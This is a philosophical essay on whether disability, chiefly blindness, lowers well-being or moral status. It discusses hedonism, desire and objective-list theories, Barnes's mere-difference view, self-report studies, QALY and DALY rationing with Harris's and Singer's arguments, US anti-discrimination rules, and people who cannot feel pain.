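According to hedonism, well-being consists of pleasure and the absence of pain. Blindness removes some pleasures, but a blind person may still be able to feel pleasure as intense and lasting as anyone else's. McMahan, who rejects hedonism, notes that on a narrow version of it, the ideal surroundings for any sentient being would provide continuous pleasure of the most intense sort. A blind person would do as well there as a sighted one, and McMahan adds that some animals might too. To claim that blindness lowers the capacity for well-being, a hedonist would have to show that the greatest pleasures are visual, and it is hard to think of a reason to believe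 that.

On desire theories, a person's life goes well to the extent that it fulfils her desires. The woman who lost her sight at forty may badly want to see her daughter's face again, a desire that nothing will satisfy. A woman born blind may have no such desire, so the same impairment can lower one woman's well-being and not the other's. The first woman's losses may also shrink as her desires change. Having fewer desires is not in itself a loss, because an addict who satisfies a craving every few minutes does not have a better life than someone with no cravings. Some desire theorists count only what people would want under ideal conditions, such as full information. Whether a fully informed blind woman would want to see is disputed.

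Objective-list theories hold that certain things, commonly including achievement, knowledge, close relationships and aesthetic experience, are good for people whether or not they want them. These theories are the most likely to count blindness as a loss, but the result depends on how broadly a theorist describes the goods. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, whose list is one of the best known, at first included the use of the five senses and held that a flourishing life requires everything on the list, which implied that blind people could not flourish. Since about 2000 her list has instead referred to being able to use the senses, to imagine and to think, which a person can do with four senses. The revised version is more believable because many blind people plainly do flourish, though that is a judgment about their lives that she could not derive from the theory.

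The bioethicist Dan Brock thought that serious disabilities can prevent people from doing valuable activities and make their lives less rich even if they are happy. Stephen Campbell, Sven Nyholm and Jennifer Walter replied that common forms of impairment are compatible in principle with achievement, happiness, knowledge and rewarding relationships. Much of the disagreement arises because they describe goods more broadly than Brock does. There is no agreed rule for deciding when two experiences are versions of the same good.

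The English philosopher G. E. Moore suggested testing whether something is good in itself by imagining it existing entirely alone. The whole experience of seeing a beautiful sunset might pass this test, but the power of sight with nothing to look at would have little or no value. On this view, sight does not belong on the list in its own right. It matters because of what people see and do with it, and whether blindness makes a life worse depends on what the person has instead.

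### Barnes on mere difference

Until recently, most philosophers assumed that disability makes people worse off even when they face no prejudice. Elizabeth Barnes calls this the bad-difference view. In *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu* (2016), she defends the mere-difference view, that disability makes a person different but does not by itself make her worse off. She restricts the claim to physical disabilities, and her main evidence is disabled people's own reports.

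Barnes accepts that disability can have drawbacks. She has limited mobility and says she would be at a disadvantage in running and lifting however well society treated her. But something can be bad in one part of a life without making the life worse overall. According to Forsdyke (2025), in *Well‐Being, Pain and the Mere‐Difference View of Disability*, Barnes compares disability to being gay, which may prevent a couple from having a child biologically related to both of them but is not bad for people overall. One benefit she cites is that blindness can free someone from self-consciousness.

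The Oxford philosophers Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu reply that disability tends to reduce a person's good options even without prejudice, and so tends to make people worse off. They point out that a deaf person cannot listen to classical music, while a hearing person can learn sign language and could even choose to become deaf. The same seems true of sight, since a sighted person can learn Braille or put on a blindfold.

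Barnes answers that armchair comparisons like this ignore experiences that only disabled people have. A sighted man in a blindfold is mostly clumsy and anxious, and has little idea what it is like to have lived without sight for thirty years. She also denies that more options mean a better life. Ebenezer Scrooge has far more options than his clerk Bob Cratchit, and the swimmer Michael Phelps has more physical ability than almost anyone, but we do not infer that either has higher well-being.

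Crawley, in *Disability, Options and Well-Being*, argues that defenders of mere difference cannot use all their arguments at once. Some say that losing options does no harm, because a blind person can get enough aesthetic experience from Mozart without paintings. They also say that disability brings benefits, such as belonging to a disabled community or being able to work in peace amid noise. But if losing an option doesn't harm a person who already has enough ways to get a good, gaining another doesn't benefit her either. In the example of the 30 free hours, adding a sixth kind of enjoyment would leave the best week at 30. A defender could reply that the extra options bring disabled people just up to the point where they have enough. Crawley finds this implausible, because the number of options disabled people have varies so much that some would still have too few.

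Crawley's argument shows that having fewer options can be a disadvantage, but he does not claim to have shown that disabled people are worse off overall. The defender could also drop the argument from special benefits and still claim that blind people have enough without them.

Kahane and Savulescu also appeal to cases in which someone causes a disability. They think it would be wrong for a pregnant woman to take a drug knowing that it would make her child deaf and blind, and they explain this by saying that the disabilities are bad. Barnes agrees that it would be wrong but explains it differently. Causing a disability interferes with someone who has not consented, and becoming disabled is usually a burden even if being disabled is not. A woman who goes blind at forty has to learn to cook, travel and read again. A child who is blind from birth does not have that burden, so Barnes's explanation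 of the pregnant woman's case has to rest on interference. Some people's intuition that she acts wrongly may be too strong for interference to explain. Barnes replies that they are probably relying on the belief that disability is bad, which is the point in dispute.

The definition of disability also affects the debate. Savulescu and Kahane (2011), in *Disability*, count a condition as a disability only if it makes a person's life likely to go worse in given circumstances. If blindness did not have this effect in some well-organised city, it would not be a disability there. This makes disability harmful by definition, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the definition cannot show whether the conditions people ordinarily call disabilities are harmful.

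The two sides may be closer than their labels suggest. The encyclopedia describes a middle position on which the effects of disability vary too much between people for any simple generalisation to hold. For example, if a disability were bad for 40 per cent of people, good for 40 per cent and neutral for 20 per cent, it would be wrong to call it likely to be bad, good or neutral for any one of them. Barnes accepts something like this when she says that the effect of a disability depends on what it is combined with. Forsdyke's main objection to her concerns chronic pain, which can be a large part of a disability, and he concludes that philosophers should stop generalising about disability as a whole. Because blindness is usually painless, his objection has little force against her view of it.

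### What disabled people report

Most evidence about how well disabled people's lives go comes from asking them. Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 people with disabilities for *The Disability Paradox* (1999), and about 54 per cent of those with serious disabilities rated their quality of life as good or excellent, far more than outsiders expect. But interviews with 153 people cannot establish how disabled people in general compare with everyone else.

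*Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978), an even better-known study by Philip Brickman and colleagues, compared 22 lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents and 22 other people. On a scale from 0 to 5, the paralysed group rated their present happiness at 2.96 on average, against 4.00 for the winners and 3.82 for the comparison group. The paralysed group's average was above the middle of the scale, which surprised many readers, but it was clearly the lowest of the three. Writers often misdescribe the study as showing that paralysed people are as happy as lottery winners. The researchers did not know how happy the winners and the paralysed people had been before the win or the accident.

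Richard Lucas avoided that problem in *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being* (2007) by using two large surveys, one German and one British, that questioned the same people year after year. He studied those who became disabled during the surveys, 679 people in the German one and 272 in the British one. The German survey followed its group for about seven years before and seven years after they became disabled. Satisfaction fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little over the following years. If satisfaction follows a bell curve, someone who started in the middle would drop to about the 34th percentile after the smaller fall and the 10th after the larger.

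Lucas's study is the strongest evidence that becoming disabled lowers people's well-being for a long time. It covers long-term disability in general, so its results may reflect painful illnesses more than blindness. People also often lose their jobs because of a disability, and surveys of this kind cannot easily separate the effect of the impairment from the effects of unemployment and poverty. Lucas followed people who became disabled, so his results provide little evidence about people who were disabled from birth.

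Evidence about blind people in particular also points to social causes. Audun Brunes, Marianne Hansen and Trond Heir interviewed 736 members of Norway's association of blind and partially sighted people for *Loneliness among adults with visual impairment* (2019). Nearly half were moderately or severely lonely, and the lonelier people were, the less satisfied they were with their lives. Loneliness was more common among those who were fully blind, but also among those who had no job or had suffered bullying or abuse. The survey cannot show whether loneliness or dissatisfaction came first, and less satisfied people may find it harder to make friends.

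The philosopher Avram Hiller reviewed this research in 2023 and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that most studies put disabled people's ratings somewhat below those of other people, and much lower for certain disabilities. He argued that prejudice cannot explain the whole difference, but he found strong support for the claim that most disabled people have good lives. His conclusions count against disability scholars who say there is no difference, and against the many people who imagine that a disabled life is barely worth living.

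An average can also hide large differences between people. The encyclopedia describes a choice between two life-saving operations with different side effects. One always leaves the patient with a moderately stiff limb. The other leaves 98 per cent of patients as well off as before or slightly better off, and 2 per cent with total paralysis and severe chronic pain. The average harm might be about the same, but many patients would strongly prefer one operation to the other. Similarly, a lower average among blind people would not show that blindness had made any particular blind person worse off.

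### Adaptation and the limits of self-reports

People who doubt the ratings often point to adaptation. A newly blind person may learn new skills, get used to unpleasant things, lower her goals, or start comparing herself with other blind people instead of her sighted friends. If she rates her life at 8 out of 10 both before and after losing her sight, she may have recovered, or she may now mean something different by 8. Some people may also overstate how well they are doing because they are tired of pity. Critics raise the same doubts about the reports of people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed.

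Whether adaptation makes a blind person's rating of her own well-being unreliable depends partly on what well-being is. If hedonism is true and she has got used to something unpleasant, her life has improved because she feels better. If a desire theory is true, her life has improved if she has replaced a goal she can't reach with one she can. On an objective list theory, these changes make her better off only through the satisfaction they bring. Learning a skill such as reading Braille is different, because it restores a source of knowledge whichever theory is true.

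Critics compare disabled people with the fox in Aesop's fable, who decided the grapes were sour after he failed to reach them. Barnes objects that the comparison assumes what it needs to prove. We know the fox is deceiving himself because we have independent reason to think the grapes are good. If the question is whether sight makes life better, no one can dismiss a blind woman's answer on the ground that sight does make life better. Barnes adds that people often wrongly ignored what gay people in the 1950s said about their own lives. Her point gives a reason for caution, although Forsdyke notes that a minority can be mistaken about what is good for its members, as in some groups that encourage extreme thinness.

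The fair policy is to treat disabled people's reports of their well-being like anyone else's. People also adapt to emigrating, divorcing and having children, and few researchers dismiss a mother's account of her life because she has got used to interrupted sleep. If adaptation makes all such reports unreliable, it also undermines disabled people's reports that their lives are going badly, and Lucas's evidence that satisfaction falls.

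Self-reports measure people's level of well-being, so a survey average is little evidence of their capacity for it. Poverty, for example, could lower a group's average even if its members were capable of lives as good as anyone's. But if a person has a high level of well-being, she must be capable of it. So if even a few blind people's lives go as well as the best sighted lives, blindness does not by itself make that level impossible.

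An objective-list theorist will want to know what a disabled person's life contains as well as how the person rates it, and many disabled people have described this. In 1990 the American writer Connie Panzarino, then 42 and mostly paralysed, needed an assistant to reposition her every twenty minutes. She described running a therapy practice, owning a house, making art by mouth, travelling, seeing her lover and taking a blender out to dinner with friends so that she could eat lobster. A reader who distrusts ratings of happiness can still see achievement, friendship, love and pleasure in her account.

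## Whether a disabled person's life counts for less when lives are to be saved

Suppose that the woman who lost her sight at forty and her sighted neighbour both need the same life-saving operation, and the hospital can perform only one. When the two had equal toothaches, neither had the better claim under equal consideration of interests. Their deaths are harder to compare, because a person who dies loses the life she would otherwise have had. If blindness makes the blind woman's life go somewhat worse, she has somewhat less to lose. A doctor who believes this about blindness and gives equal weight to equal interests will operate on the neighbour.

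The doctor can favour the neighbour without assuming that she has lower moral status. Suppose the neighbour's remaining years are worth 10 to him and hers are worth 8 to her. If status multiplies these values, both multipliers can be 1 and his total is still higher. Health services regularly face choices like this, though usually between groups of patients, and economists have developed measures that make the calculation explicit.

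### QALYs, DALYs and the weight for blindness

The quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, combines how long people live with how well. One year in full health counts as 1, a year in worse health as less than 1, and being dead as 0. A treatment's benefit is the number of QALYs it adds. The British economist Alan Williams, one of the measure's main developers, wanted health services to give priority to treatments with a low cost per QALY.

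The disability-adjusted life year (DALY) measures loss of health instead of gain. Its best-known use is in the Global Burden of Disease study, which compares the harm done by diseases and injuries. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries* (GBD 2023 Disease and Injury and Risk Factor Collaborators, 2025) explains that DALYs are the sum of years of life lost and years lived with disability. Years of life lost are the number of deaths multiplied by the standard life expectancy at the age of death. Years lived with disability are the number of people with a condition multiplied by a disability weight, which runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state equivalent to death.

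The study's weight for blindness is 0.187, with an uncertainty interval of 0.124 to 0.260. Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues (2015), in *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study*, derived this weight from the answers of about 61,000 people. Some took part in household or telephone surveys in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and others answered online. Each respondent read short descriptions of two imaginary people with different conditions and chose the healthier one. The more evenly respondents split, the closer together the researchers placed the two conditions. They then used other questions, which compared the benefits of whole health programmes, to set the weights on a scale from 0 to 1. *Global, regional, and national years lived with disability due to blindness* used the same weight for the 2019 round of the study.

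The disability weight given to blindness depends heavily on the question survey respondents are asked. According to *The Lancet Global Health Commission on Global Eye Health*, nine studies between 1994 and 2015 produced weights from 0.600 down to 0.173. One reason is that researchers moved from measuring lost well-being to measuring lost health. *The Peter Watson Memorial Lecture "Vision for the World"* explains that earlier surveys asked who was more disabled, while later ones asked who was less healthy, and many respondents thought blind people were perfectly healthy and just couldn't see. The World Health Organization later settled on 0.338 for its own estimates.

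Small changes in the description also affect the weights. When Salomon and colleagues added difficulty communicating and relating to other people to the description of complete deafness, its weight rose from 0.033 to 0.215. Adding incontinence to the description of a treated spinal injury below the neck raised that weight from 0.047 to 0.296. The figure of 0.187 for blindness therefore measures how unhealthy strangers judge a briefly described blind person to be, and does not show that a blind person's life goes 18.7 per cent worse than a sighted person's.

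### Ten more years for two patients

Suppose the operation would give either patient ten more years but would not restore the woman's sight. QALY scores usually come from different surveys than disability weights do, but for illustration we can use one minus the disability weight. On the current weight, each of her years counts as 0.813, so the operation gains 8.13 QALYs for her and 10 for her neighbour. The table repeats the calculation with two of the other published weights.

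| Weight for blindness | QALYs gained, blind patient | QALYs gained, sighted patient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.187 (Global Burden of Disease) | 8.13 | 10 |
| 0.338 (World Health Organization) | 6.62 | 10 |
| 0.600 (1994) | 4.00 | 10 |

The neighbour ranks first in every row, but the size of the gap varies widely. With the 1994 weight, saving two sighted patients scores the same as saving five blind ones, although everyone gains the same ten years.

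The score can count against her even when nobody is competing with her for the operation. If the operation costs £40,000, each QALY costs £4,000 for him and about £4,920 for her. A health service that refused to pay more than £4,500 per QALY would operate on him but not on her.

Whether the DALY ranks the blind patient lower depends on whether the analyst counts only the years of life saved or also her existing blindness. If the two patients are the same age, the study applies the same standard life expectancy to both, so postponing either death by ten years removes about ten years of life lost. But she will spend those ten years blind, and in a full count of the population's burden they add 10 × 0.187, or 1.87, years lived with disability. The net reduction in her case is then 8.13 DALYs, the same as the QALY figure.

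Some health states have QALY scores below zero, meaning they are rated worse than being dead. *The QALY is ableist* points out that extending the life of someone in such a state produces negative QALYs. Ten more years at −0.1 come to −1 QALY, so maximising QALYs would mean letting the patient die even if the treatment is free and she badly wants it. Blindness scores well above zero on all the weights above, but some severe physical disabilities may not.

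### Harris's double jeopardy objection

The British philosopher John Harris made the most influential objection to using QALYs to choose between patients. In *QALYfying the value of life*, Harris (1987) accepted that QALYs are useful for choosing between treatments for one patient. If people would rather have a shorter, healthier life than a longer one in severe discomfort, the treatment with more QALYs is better for that patient. But it doesn't follow that a patient who stands to gain more QALYs should take priority over someone else. A man may prefer one healthy year to three uncomfortable ones without agreeing that he should be left to die so that a stranger can have a healthy year.

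Harris imagined seven people who will all die without treatment. Six would gain one year each. The seventh, George, would gain seven years, but his operation costs five times as much as each of the others. Treating the six would cost 6 units and yield 6 QALYs, while treating George would cost 5 units and yield 7. A hospital following the QALY rule would treat George and let the other six die. Harris held that each life counts for one, so a hospital should save as many lives as it can, not as many life-years.

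Harris said that disabled patients face "double jeopardy". Someone has an accident that will leave him paraplegic if he survives, and because his quality of life will be lower, the QALY rule may also put him behind other patients for the treatment that would save him. Harris imagined a rival patient who would recover fully but die after about five years, and pointed out that both might want to live equally strongly. Preferring the rival because of the paraplegia treats the accident victim's desire to live as worth less.

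Ranking patients by the quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) that treatment would gain lowers a disabled patient's priority when the treatment extends life without changing the disability, but it can raise their priority when the treatment cures the disability. In the example that *Healthcare Allocation Without Disability Discrimination* uses, a year with paraplegia scores 0.55, so curing it gains 0.45 QALYs a year. That is likely to be far more than a surgeon could gain by repairing an unstable ankle, so the paraplegic patient would be treated first.

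Williams replied to Harris in the same journal. He thought a given improvement in health has equal value no matter who gets it, and that a health service should provide it unless doing so prevents a greater improvement for someone else. He accused Harris of holding that everyone has an equal right to be kept alive, however poor their prognosis and whatever sacrifices others must make.

### The veil of ignorance

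Peter Singer, John McKie, Helga Kuhse and Jeff Richardson gave a fuller defence in 1995. Their paper, *Double jeopardy and the use of QALYs in health care allocation*, responds to the charge that the QALY gives a lower value to preserving the lives of people with permanent disabilities. Their main argument, as described in Pomona College's *Philosophy 33* teaching notes, borrows Rawls's veil of ignorance. People behind the veil choose rules without knowing who they will be, so they cannot favour themselves.

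Suppose that half of the people who need the operation are blind and half are sighted, and that the hospital can treat only one patient in each pair of one blind and one sighted person. Under the QALY rule, the sighted patient always gets the operation. Someone behind the veil has a 50 per cent chance of being sighted and gaining 10 QALYs, so their average gain under this rule is 5 QALYs. If the hospital tosses a coin for each pair instead, they have the same 50 per cent chance of surviving, but half of the survivors are blind, so the average gain is about 4.53 QALYs. Someone who accepts the scores and wants the best prospects for themselves will choose the QALY rule.

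Further notes from Pomona College challenge Harris with two cases. In the first, Michele, who is paraplegic, and Nina, who has a limp, both need the only available heart. Michele would gain 20 QALYs and Nina 38. In the second, Otto and Richard have about the same quality of life, but Otto has another condition that will kill him in 20 years, while Richard can expect to live 38. Many people would give Richard the heart. If a hospital may prefer him because he has more to gain, it is hard to see why it should not be allowed to prefer Nina for the same reason.

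Harris can answer this consistently, because he also refuses to rank patients by life expectancy. But if 20 years and 38 years count equally, it is not obvious why 2 years and 38 years should not. He does allow that a remission of hours or days may not be worth having, but he leaves that judgment to the patient. Someone who prefers Richard could also treat the two cases differently. Richard's advantage is extra years of life, and nobody disputes that 38 years are more than 20. Nina's advantage depends on a judgment that many wheelchair users would reject, that a year with a limp is much better than a year in a wheelchair.

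Harris (1995) replied in *Double jeopardy and the veil of ignorance* that the QALY remained open to his objection. In their answer, *Double jeopardy, the equal value of lives and the veil of ignorance*, Singer's group wrote that he rejected both the assumption that lives can differ in value and the appeal to the veil. He also argued that the QALY rule would make only half of the people eligible for survival, while a random method would make everyone eligible. McKie, Kuhse and colleagues answered in *Another peep behind the veil* that a 100 per cent chance of a 50 per cent chance is still a 50 per cent chance.

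They are right on that point, as the figures above show. Behind the veil, eligibility has no value beyond the chance of survival it brings. But the blind woman knows that she is blind, and under the QALY rule her chance in any such contest is zero, while a coin toss would give her one half. To justify the rule to her, its defender has to say that she would have accepted the gamble before she knew. She never accepted it, and hypothetical consent seems a weak reason to give someone for letting her die. Rawls would not have let the people behind his veil reason this way either, since he denied them any knowledge of the probabilities and expected them to guard against the worst outcome.

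The argument would also support choosing patients by sex or race, since Harris noted that patients of one sex or race may do better than others after a particular operation. If women lived longer than men after a heart transplant, someone behind the veil would choose a rule that always put women first. Singer and his colleagues must either accept that rule or explain why disability is different. The argument also depends on the quality-of-life scores. If ten years of life are as good for a blind person as for a sighted person, both rules are worth 5 QALYs, and someone behind the veil has no reason to prefer sighted patients.

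### What the public prefers

Defenders of QALYs often point out that most people say they would give up some of their remaining lifetime to be healthier, so the public rates a year in poor health below a year in good health. This does not show whether the public wants hospitals to use those ratings to decide whom to save.

Researchers can test this with person trade-off questions, which ask how many people with a certain condition a programme would have to save to be as good as one that saves 100 people in full health. If paraplegia scores 0.55, the QALY predicts an answer of about 182. Respondents who think the lives have equal claims will answer 100.

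Peter Ubel, an American physician who studies medical decisions, surveyed people on this question with Jeff Richardson and José Luis Pinto Prades for *Life-Saving Treatments and Disabilities* (1999). Most respondents thought it equally important to save patients with paraplegia and patients who could return to full health. The Norwegian economist Erik Nord and his colleagues, including Singer and Kuhse, had found similar views among Australians in *Maximizing Health Benefits vs Egalitarianism* (1995). Their survey showed very limited support for maximising health when this meant less access to care for people with little potential to improve.

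These are answers to hypothetical questions, and some respondents may choose equality because they dislike comparing lives. Popular opinion can also be wrong, as it often has been about disabled people. Still, the results make it hard for a government to defend ranking disabled patients lower on the ground that the public wants it, since people who rate disability as a loss of health mostly refuse to apply that rating when choosing whom to save.

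The public's views may seem inconsistent. Take three operations, each of which gives a patient ten more years. The first saves the blind woman and leaves her blind, the second saves her and restores her sight, and the third saves her sighted neighbour. If all three are equally valuable because each saves one life, restoring her sight is worth nothing, which is absurd. If restoring sight adds 1.87 to the value of ten more years, the second operation scores 11.87 and the third scores 10. The hospital must then prefer her to her neighbour, which is also uncomfortable because both would live ten sighted years.

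The difficulty disappears if a person's claim to be saved is not an amount of value. The woman has good reason to prefer the second operation to the first, since it is better for her. But when the hospital chooses between her and her neighbour, each stands to lose everything, so it can regard their claims as equal without holding that survival is all that matters to either of them. This fits Harris's distinction between using QALYs to choose a treatment for one patient and using them to choose among patients. However, it means giving up a single score that ranks every use of a hospital's money, the feature that made the QALY attractive to budget planners.

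### Singer's newborn with haemophilia

Singer's best-known claim about disability and killing, in *Practical Ethics*, concerns newborn babies. He imagines a woman who plans to have two children and whose second child has haemophilia, a disorder in which the blood does not clot properly. If the baby lives, caring for him may prevent her from having a third child. If he dies, she will have another. Singer assumes that the baby's life would be worth living. But he argues that, on the total view, which adds up the well-being of everyone who might exist, the gain of a happier life can outweigh the loss of a happy one. Killing the baby would then be right if it had no bad effects on anyone else.

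One of the argument's two claims concerns moral status. It holds that newborn babies are not persons, because they have no awareness of themselves as existing over time and no desires about their future. On this view, killing a newborn is less wrong than killing a person, and another baby may be able to replace it. The claim applies to every newborn, so the baby with haemophilia has the same status as any other. If the claim is true, replacing him would be no worse than replacing a healthy baby with one who could expect an even happier life.

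Disability enters Singer's argument only through the claim about expected well-being, which is that a child with haemophilia can expect a less happy life than the child who would be born instead. Suppose the first child's life would contain 40 units of well-being and the next child's would contain 50. On the total view, replacing the first child with the next gains 10 units. On what Singer calls the prior existence view, only those who already exist, or will exist whatever anyone decides, count. The next child is therefore left out, and killing the first is a loss of 40 units. So even someone who accepts Singer's claims about newborns and about haemophilia needs the total view to reach his conclusion.

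The blind bus driver is not replaceable in Singer's view, because she knows she has a future and wants to live it. Harriet McBryde Johnson, who was born with a muscle-wasting disease, described how the same position applied to her in *Unspeakable Conversations*, her 2003 account of debating Singer. She wrote that he did not want to kill her, but thought her parents should have had the option of killing the baby she once was.

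Johnson mainly attacked the claim about well-being. She denied that disabled people are worse off in any meaningful sense, because too many other things affect how a life goes, and she argued that disability does not predict quality of life. She also objected to the idea of replacement, arguing that people are not interchangeable. She compared herself with her non-disabled brother Mac, the next child born after her, and said that each had such a peculiar mixture of gifts and flaws that they could not be measured on the same scale.

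Singer can reply that he needs only a probability. Averages can be informative even if they tell parents little about their own child, and self-reported well-being is somewhat lower on average among disabled people as a group. But the evidence for this is weakest for people disabled from birth, and haemophilia is now far more treatable than when Singer first used the example. Johnson's comparison with her brother raises a deeper problem for him. If no scale can rank two such lives, the total view cannot add up their value. Taken strictly, her point would make it hard to explain why haemophilia is worth preventing in a future child, as most people think it is. She could accept that it is worth preventing and still deny that this tells anyone which of two children will have the better life.

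### What the law allows

American law has mostly been in line with Harris's view. *Bubbles under the wallpaper* reports that Oregon tried to use QALYs to set priorities in health care, but the attempt failed on antidiscrimination grounds. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 contains a narrow ban, quoted in a letter to the government from AAFA (2023), an American asthma and allergy charity. Officials may not use a cost-per-QALY threshold, or any similar measure that discounts the value of a life because of disability, to decide what Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and some disabled people, will cover. *A principled approach to non-discrimination in cost-effectiveness* describes a comparable rule in the Inflation Reduction Act. When the agency that runs Medicare evaluates medicines, it may not treat extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as less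 valuable than extending anyone else's.

The broadest restriction is a regulation of May 2024, *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Programs or Activities* (2024). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued it under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, which prohibits disability discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. Its provision on rationing appears in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Value assessment methods* (2024). Organisations that receive HHS money may not use any measure that "discounts the value of life extension on the basis of disability" to deny disabled people a treatment or to give them an unequal opportunity to get it.

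A hospital that receives this money could not put the neighbour first on the grounds that he would gain 10 QALYs and the blind woman 8.13. It could still compare two drugs by how well they relieve pain. Groom Law Group's *HHS Updates Regulations Implementing Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act* notes that the rule still allows non-discriminatory uses of such methods, and that it is broader than the limit in the Affordable Care Act.

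A federal court has since struck out other parts of the regulation. According to News From The States' *After states sue, Trump administration walks away from disability rights enforcement* (2026), the case began when conservative-led states sued to block protections for transgender people. In August 2026 the department, until then the defendant, joined the states in asking the court to remove the requirement to serve disabled people in the most integrated setting appropriate to their needs. The court agreed on 23 September. The provision on value assessment is not among the struck-out provisions listed in LeadingAge's *Integration Mandate Provisions Vacated from HHS' Section 504 Regulation* (2026), so it appears to remain in force. The order also left Section 504 itself unchanged, but the case shows how much such a rule depends on a government willing to defend it. In NPR's *Trump administration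 reverses stance on integration of people with disabilities* (2026), a disability advocate said that disabled people still have a right to integration on paper, but that its enforcement is a serious question.

Britain's National Health Service, by contrast, still relies on QALYs in deciding which treatments to fund, but officials normally use them to judge a treatment for a whole group of patients, not to choose between individual patients.

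### Equal status or equal treatment

Whether maximising well-being denies the blind woman equal status depends partly on what equal status means. For a utilitarian, it means that her well-being counts in full towards the total, which it does. A QALY has the same value in her life as in her neighbour's, and the claim is that the operation gives her fewer of them. *Refined utilitarianism in practice* reports the criticism that the method treats some QALYs as worth more than others depending on who receives them, but this misdescribes the method.

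Now suppose that the neighbour has a bad heart and would gain only 8.13 QALYs from the operation, the same as she would. A doctor who thought that blind people had lower status would still choose him, but a doctor who was only maximising QALYs would toss a coin. If he would gain only 8, the second doctor would save her.

Many philosophers think that if someone has full moral status, we have strong reasons to treat her fairly as well as to count her in the total. If fairness entitles each person to some chance of rescue when the alternative is death, a rule that always prefers an otherwise similar sighted patient denies a blind patient something her status entitles her to. *Cost-Effectiveness and the Distinction Between Quantitative and Qualitative Disability Discrimination* defines a policy as indirectly discriminatory if it imposes disadvantages on a group that are out of proportion to the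 benefits it brings others. Saving the neighbour instead of the woman gains 1.87 QALYs but leaves her no chance of living. That looks disproportionate, although it would look less so if he stood to gain thirty years and she stood to gain one.

Maximising benefit therefore conflicts with treating these two patients equally, but it conflicts with their equal moral status only on theories where that status includes a claim to a fair chance of rescue. These theories better explain why most people would toss a coin to choose between the patients. A utilitarian who rejects those theories may be wrong about fairness, but is not ranking blind people as lesser beings.

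Negative scores, which rate a condition as worse than death, are harder to excuse on any theory. If a patient wants to live and a hospital lets her die because strangers gave her condition such a score, it replaces her judgment of her life with theirs. That treats her view of her own good as if it did not matter, which is close to denying her full moral status.

A hospital can also go wrong by counting selectively. To maximise well-being, it would have to consider the neighbour's loneliness, debts and unhappy marriage, any of which might reduce his well-being more than blindness reduces hers. He may also have a bad back, and on the scale of Salomon and colleagues the most severe low back pain has a weight of at least 0.372, about twice that of blindness. A hospital that considered only whether a patient could see would not be maximising well-being, and blind people could fairly complain that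 it had singled them out.

Even a scrupulous maximiser has little to go on in the woman's case. The published weights for blindness differ more than threefold, the current one measures health rather than well-being, and a surgeon can't use any of them to predict how well her own next ten years will go. The difference is so small and doubtful that very little is lost by tossing a coin.

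## Disabilities that change the capacity to feel

Blind people can still enjoy and dislike things, but a few bodily conditions affect that ability. Some people never feel pain, some feel pain that does not bother them, and some researchers have thought that emotions weaken after a spinal cord injury. These conditions are harder for a sentientist to account for than blindness because they change valenced experience. If an intact mind means an unchanged capacity to feel good and bad, the intact-mind argument may not cover these people. A sentientist has to argue instead that this capacity can change a good deal without lowering a person's moral status.

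### People who never feel pain

*An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* (Cox, Reimann and colleagues, 2006) describes a ten-year-old boy in Pakistan who felt no pain and performed in the street by putting knives through his arms and walking on burning coals. He died around his fourteenth birthday after jumping off the roof of a house.

The researchers then examined six children from three other families, aged 4 to 14. None had ever felt pain. All had bitten their lips or tongue badly when they were small, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. The older children had worked out which events ought to hurt, and sometimes acted as if in pain after a football tackle. All six could feel touch, warmth, cold, pressure and tickling, and their parents, teachers and doctors considered their intelligence normal.

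The cause is a fault in the gene SCN9A, which carries the instructions for a sodium channel, a tiny pore in the membrane of the nerve cells that detect injury. When the pore opens, sodium flows into the cell and helps to start an electrical signal. Each child had inherited two faulty copies. Cox and colleagues put normal and faulty versions of the gene into cells and measured the current. The normal version produced a peak of about 373 units, and the three faulty versions produced 5 or 6, which was no different from the background. In these children, the nerve signal that normally follows an injury probably never starts. The researchers could not rule out an effect in the brain as well, but the gene is much less active there.

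Even this condition may not rule out pain for life. Wheeler, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Case Report*, describe a 37-year-old woman with faulty copies of the same gene. She broke her pelvis in several places, probably during a painless labour, and nobody noticed for two months. The injury also pressed on a nerve. She began to feel buzzing and electric shocks in her legs and a vice-like squeezing in her pelvis when she walked, and she still had these symptoms six years after the birth. She says that she "suffers" if she walks too far, and she went to a pain clinic for help. Since she had never felt pain before, she may not mean by it what other people mean, but the sensations were bad for her, and that is what matters to a sentientist.

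Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, lacks anxiety as well as pain. At 66 she had a thumb operation that is normally very painful, and afterwards she rated her pain at 0 out of 10 and took nothing stronger than paracetamol. Habib, Okorokov and colleagues (2019) report in *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide* that she often noticed a burn only when she smelled her own flesh burning. She scored 0 on questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said she never panicked, even in a recent road accident. The researchers found her talkative, happy and optimistic.

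Cameron has a small deletion in her DNA next to the gene FAAH, and a common variant of FAAH itself. The gene makes an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a substance the body produces that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Her blood contained about 70 per cent more anandamide than the average for four other people, and about three times as much of two related substances. Her son, who has only the deletion, is partly insensitive to pain. These findings are good evidence about her lack of pain but weaker evidence about her mood, since many cheerful people have nothing unusual in their blood. She is not entirely free of bad feelings. Morphine gave her severe nausea for two days, and after a hip replacement she once rated her pain at 1.

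### Pain that does not bother the person

People with pain asymbolia feel pain but do not seem to mind it. The condition is very rare and follows brain damage. In *Asymbolia for Pain* (1988), the neurologists Marcelo Berthier, Sergio Starkstein and Ramón Leiguarda described six patients whose brain damage included the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain. The patients recognised painful stimuli as painful and could tell sharp from dull. But they did not pull away or grimace as other people would, and some smiled or laughed during the testing.

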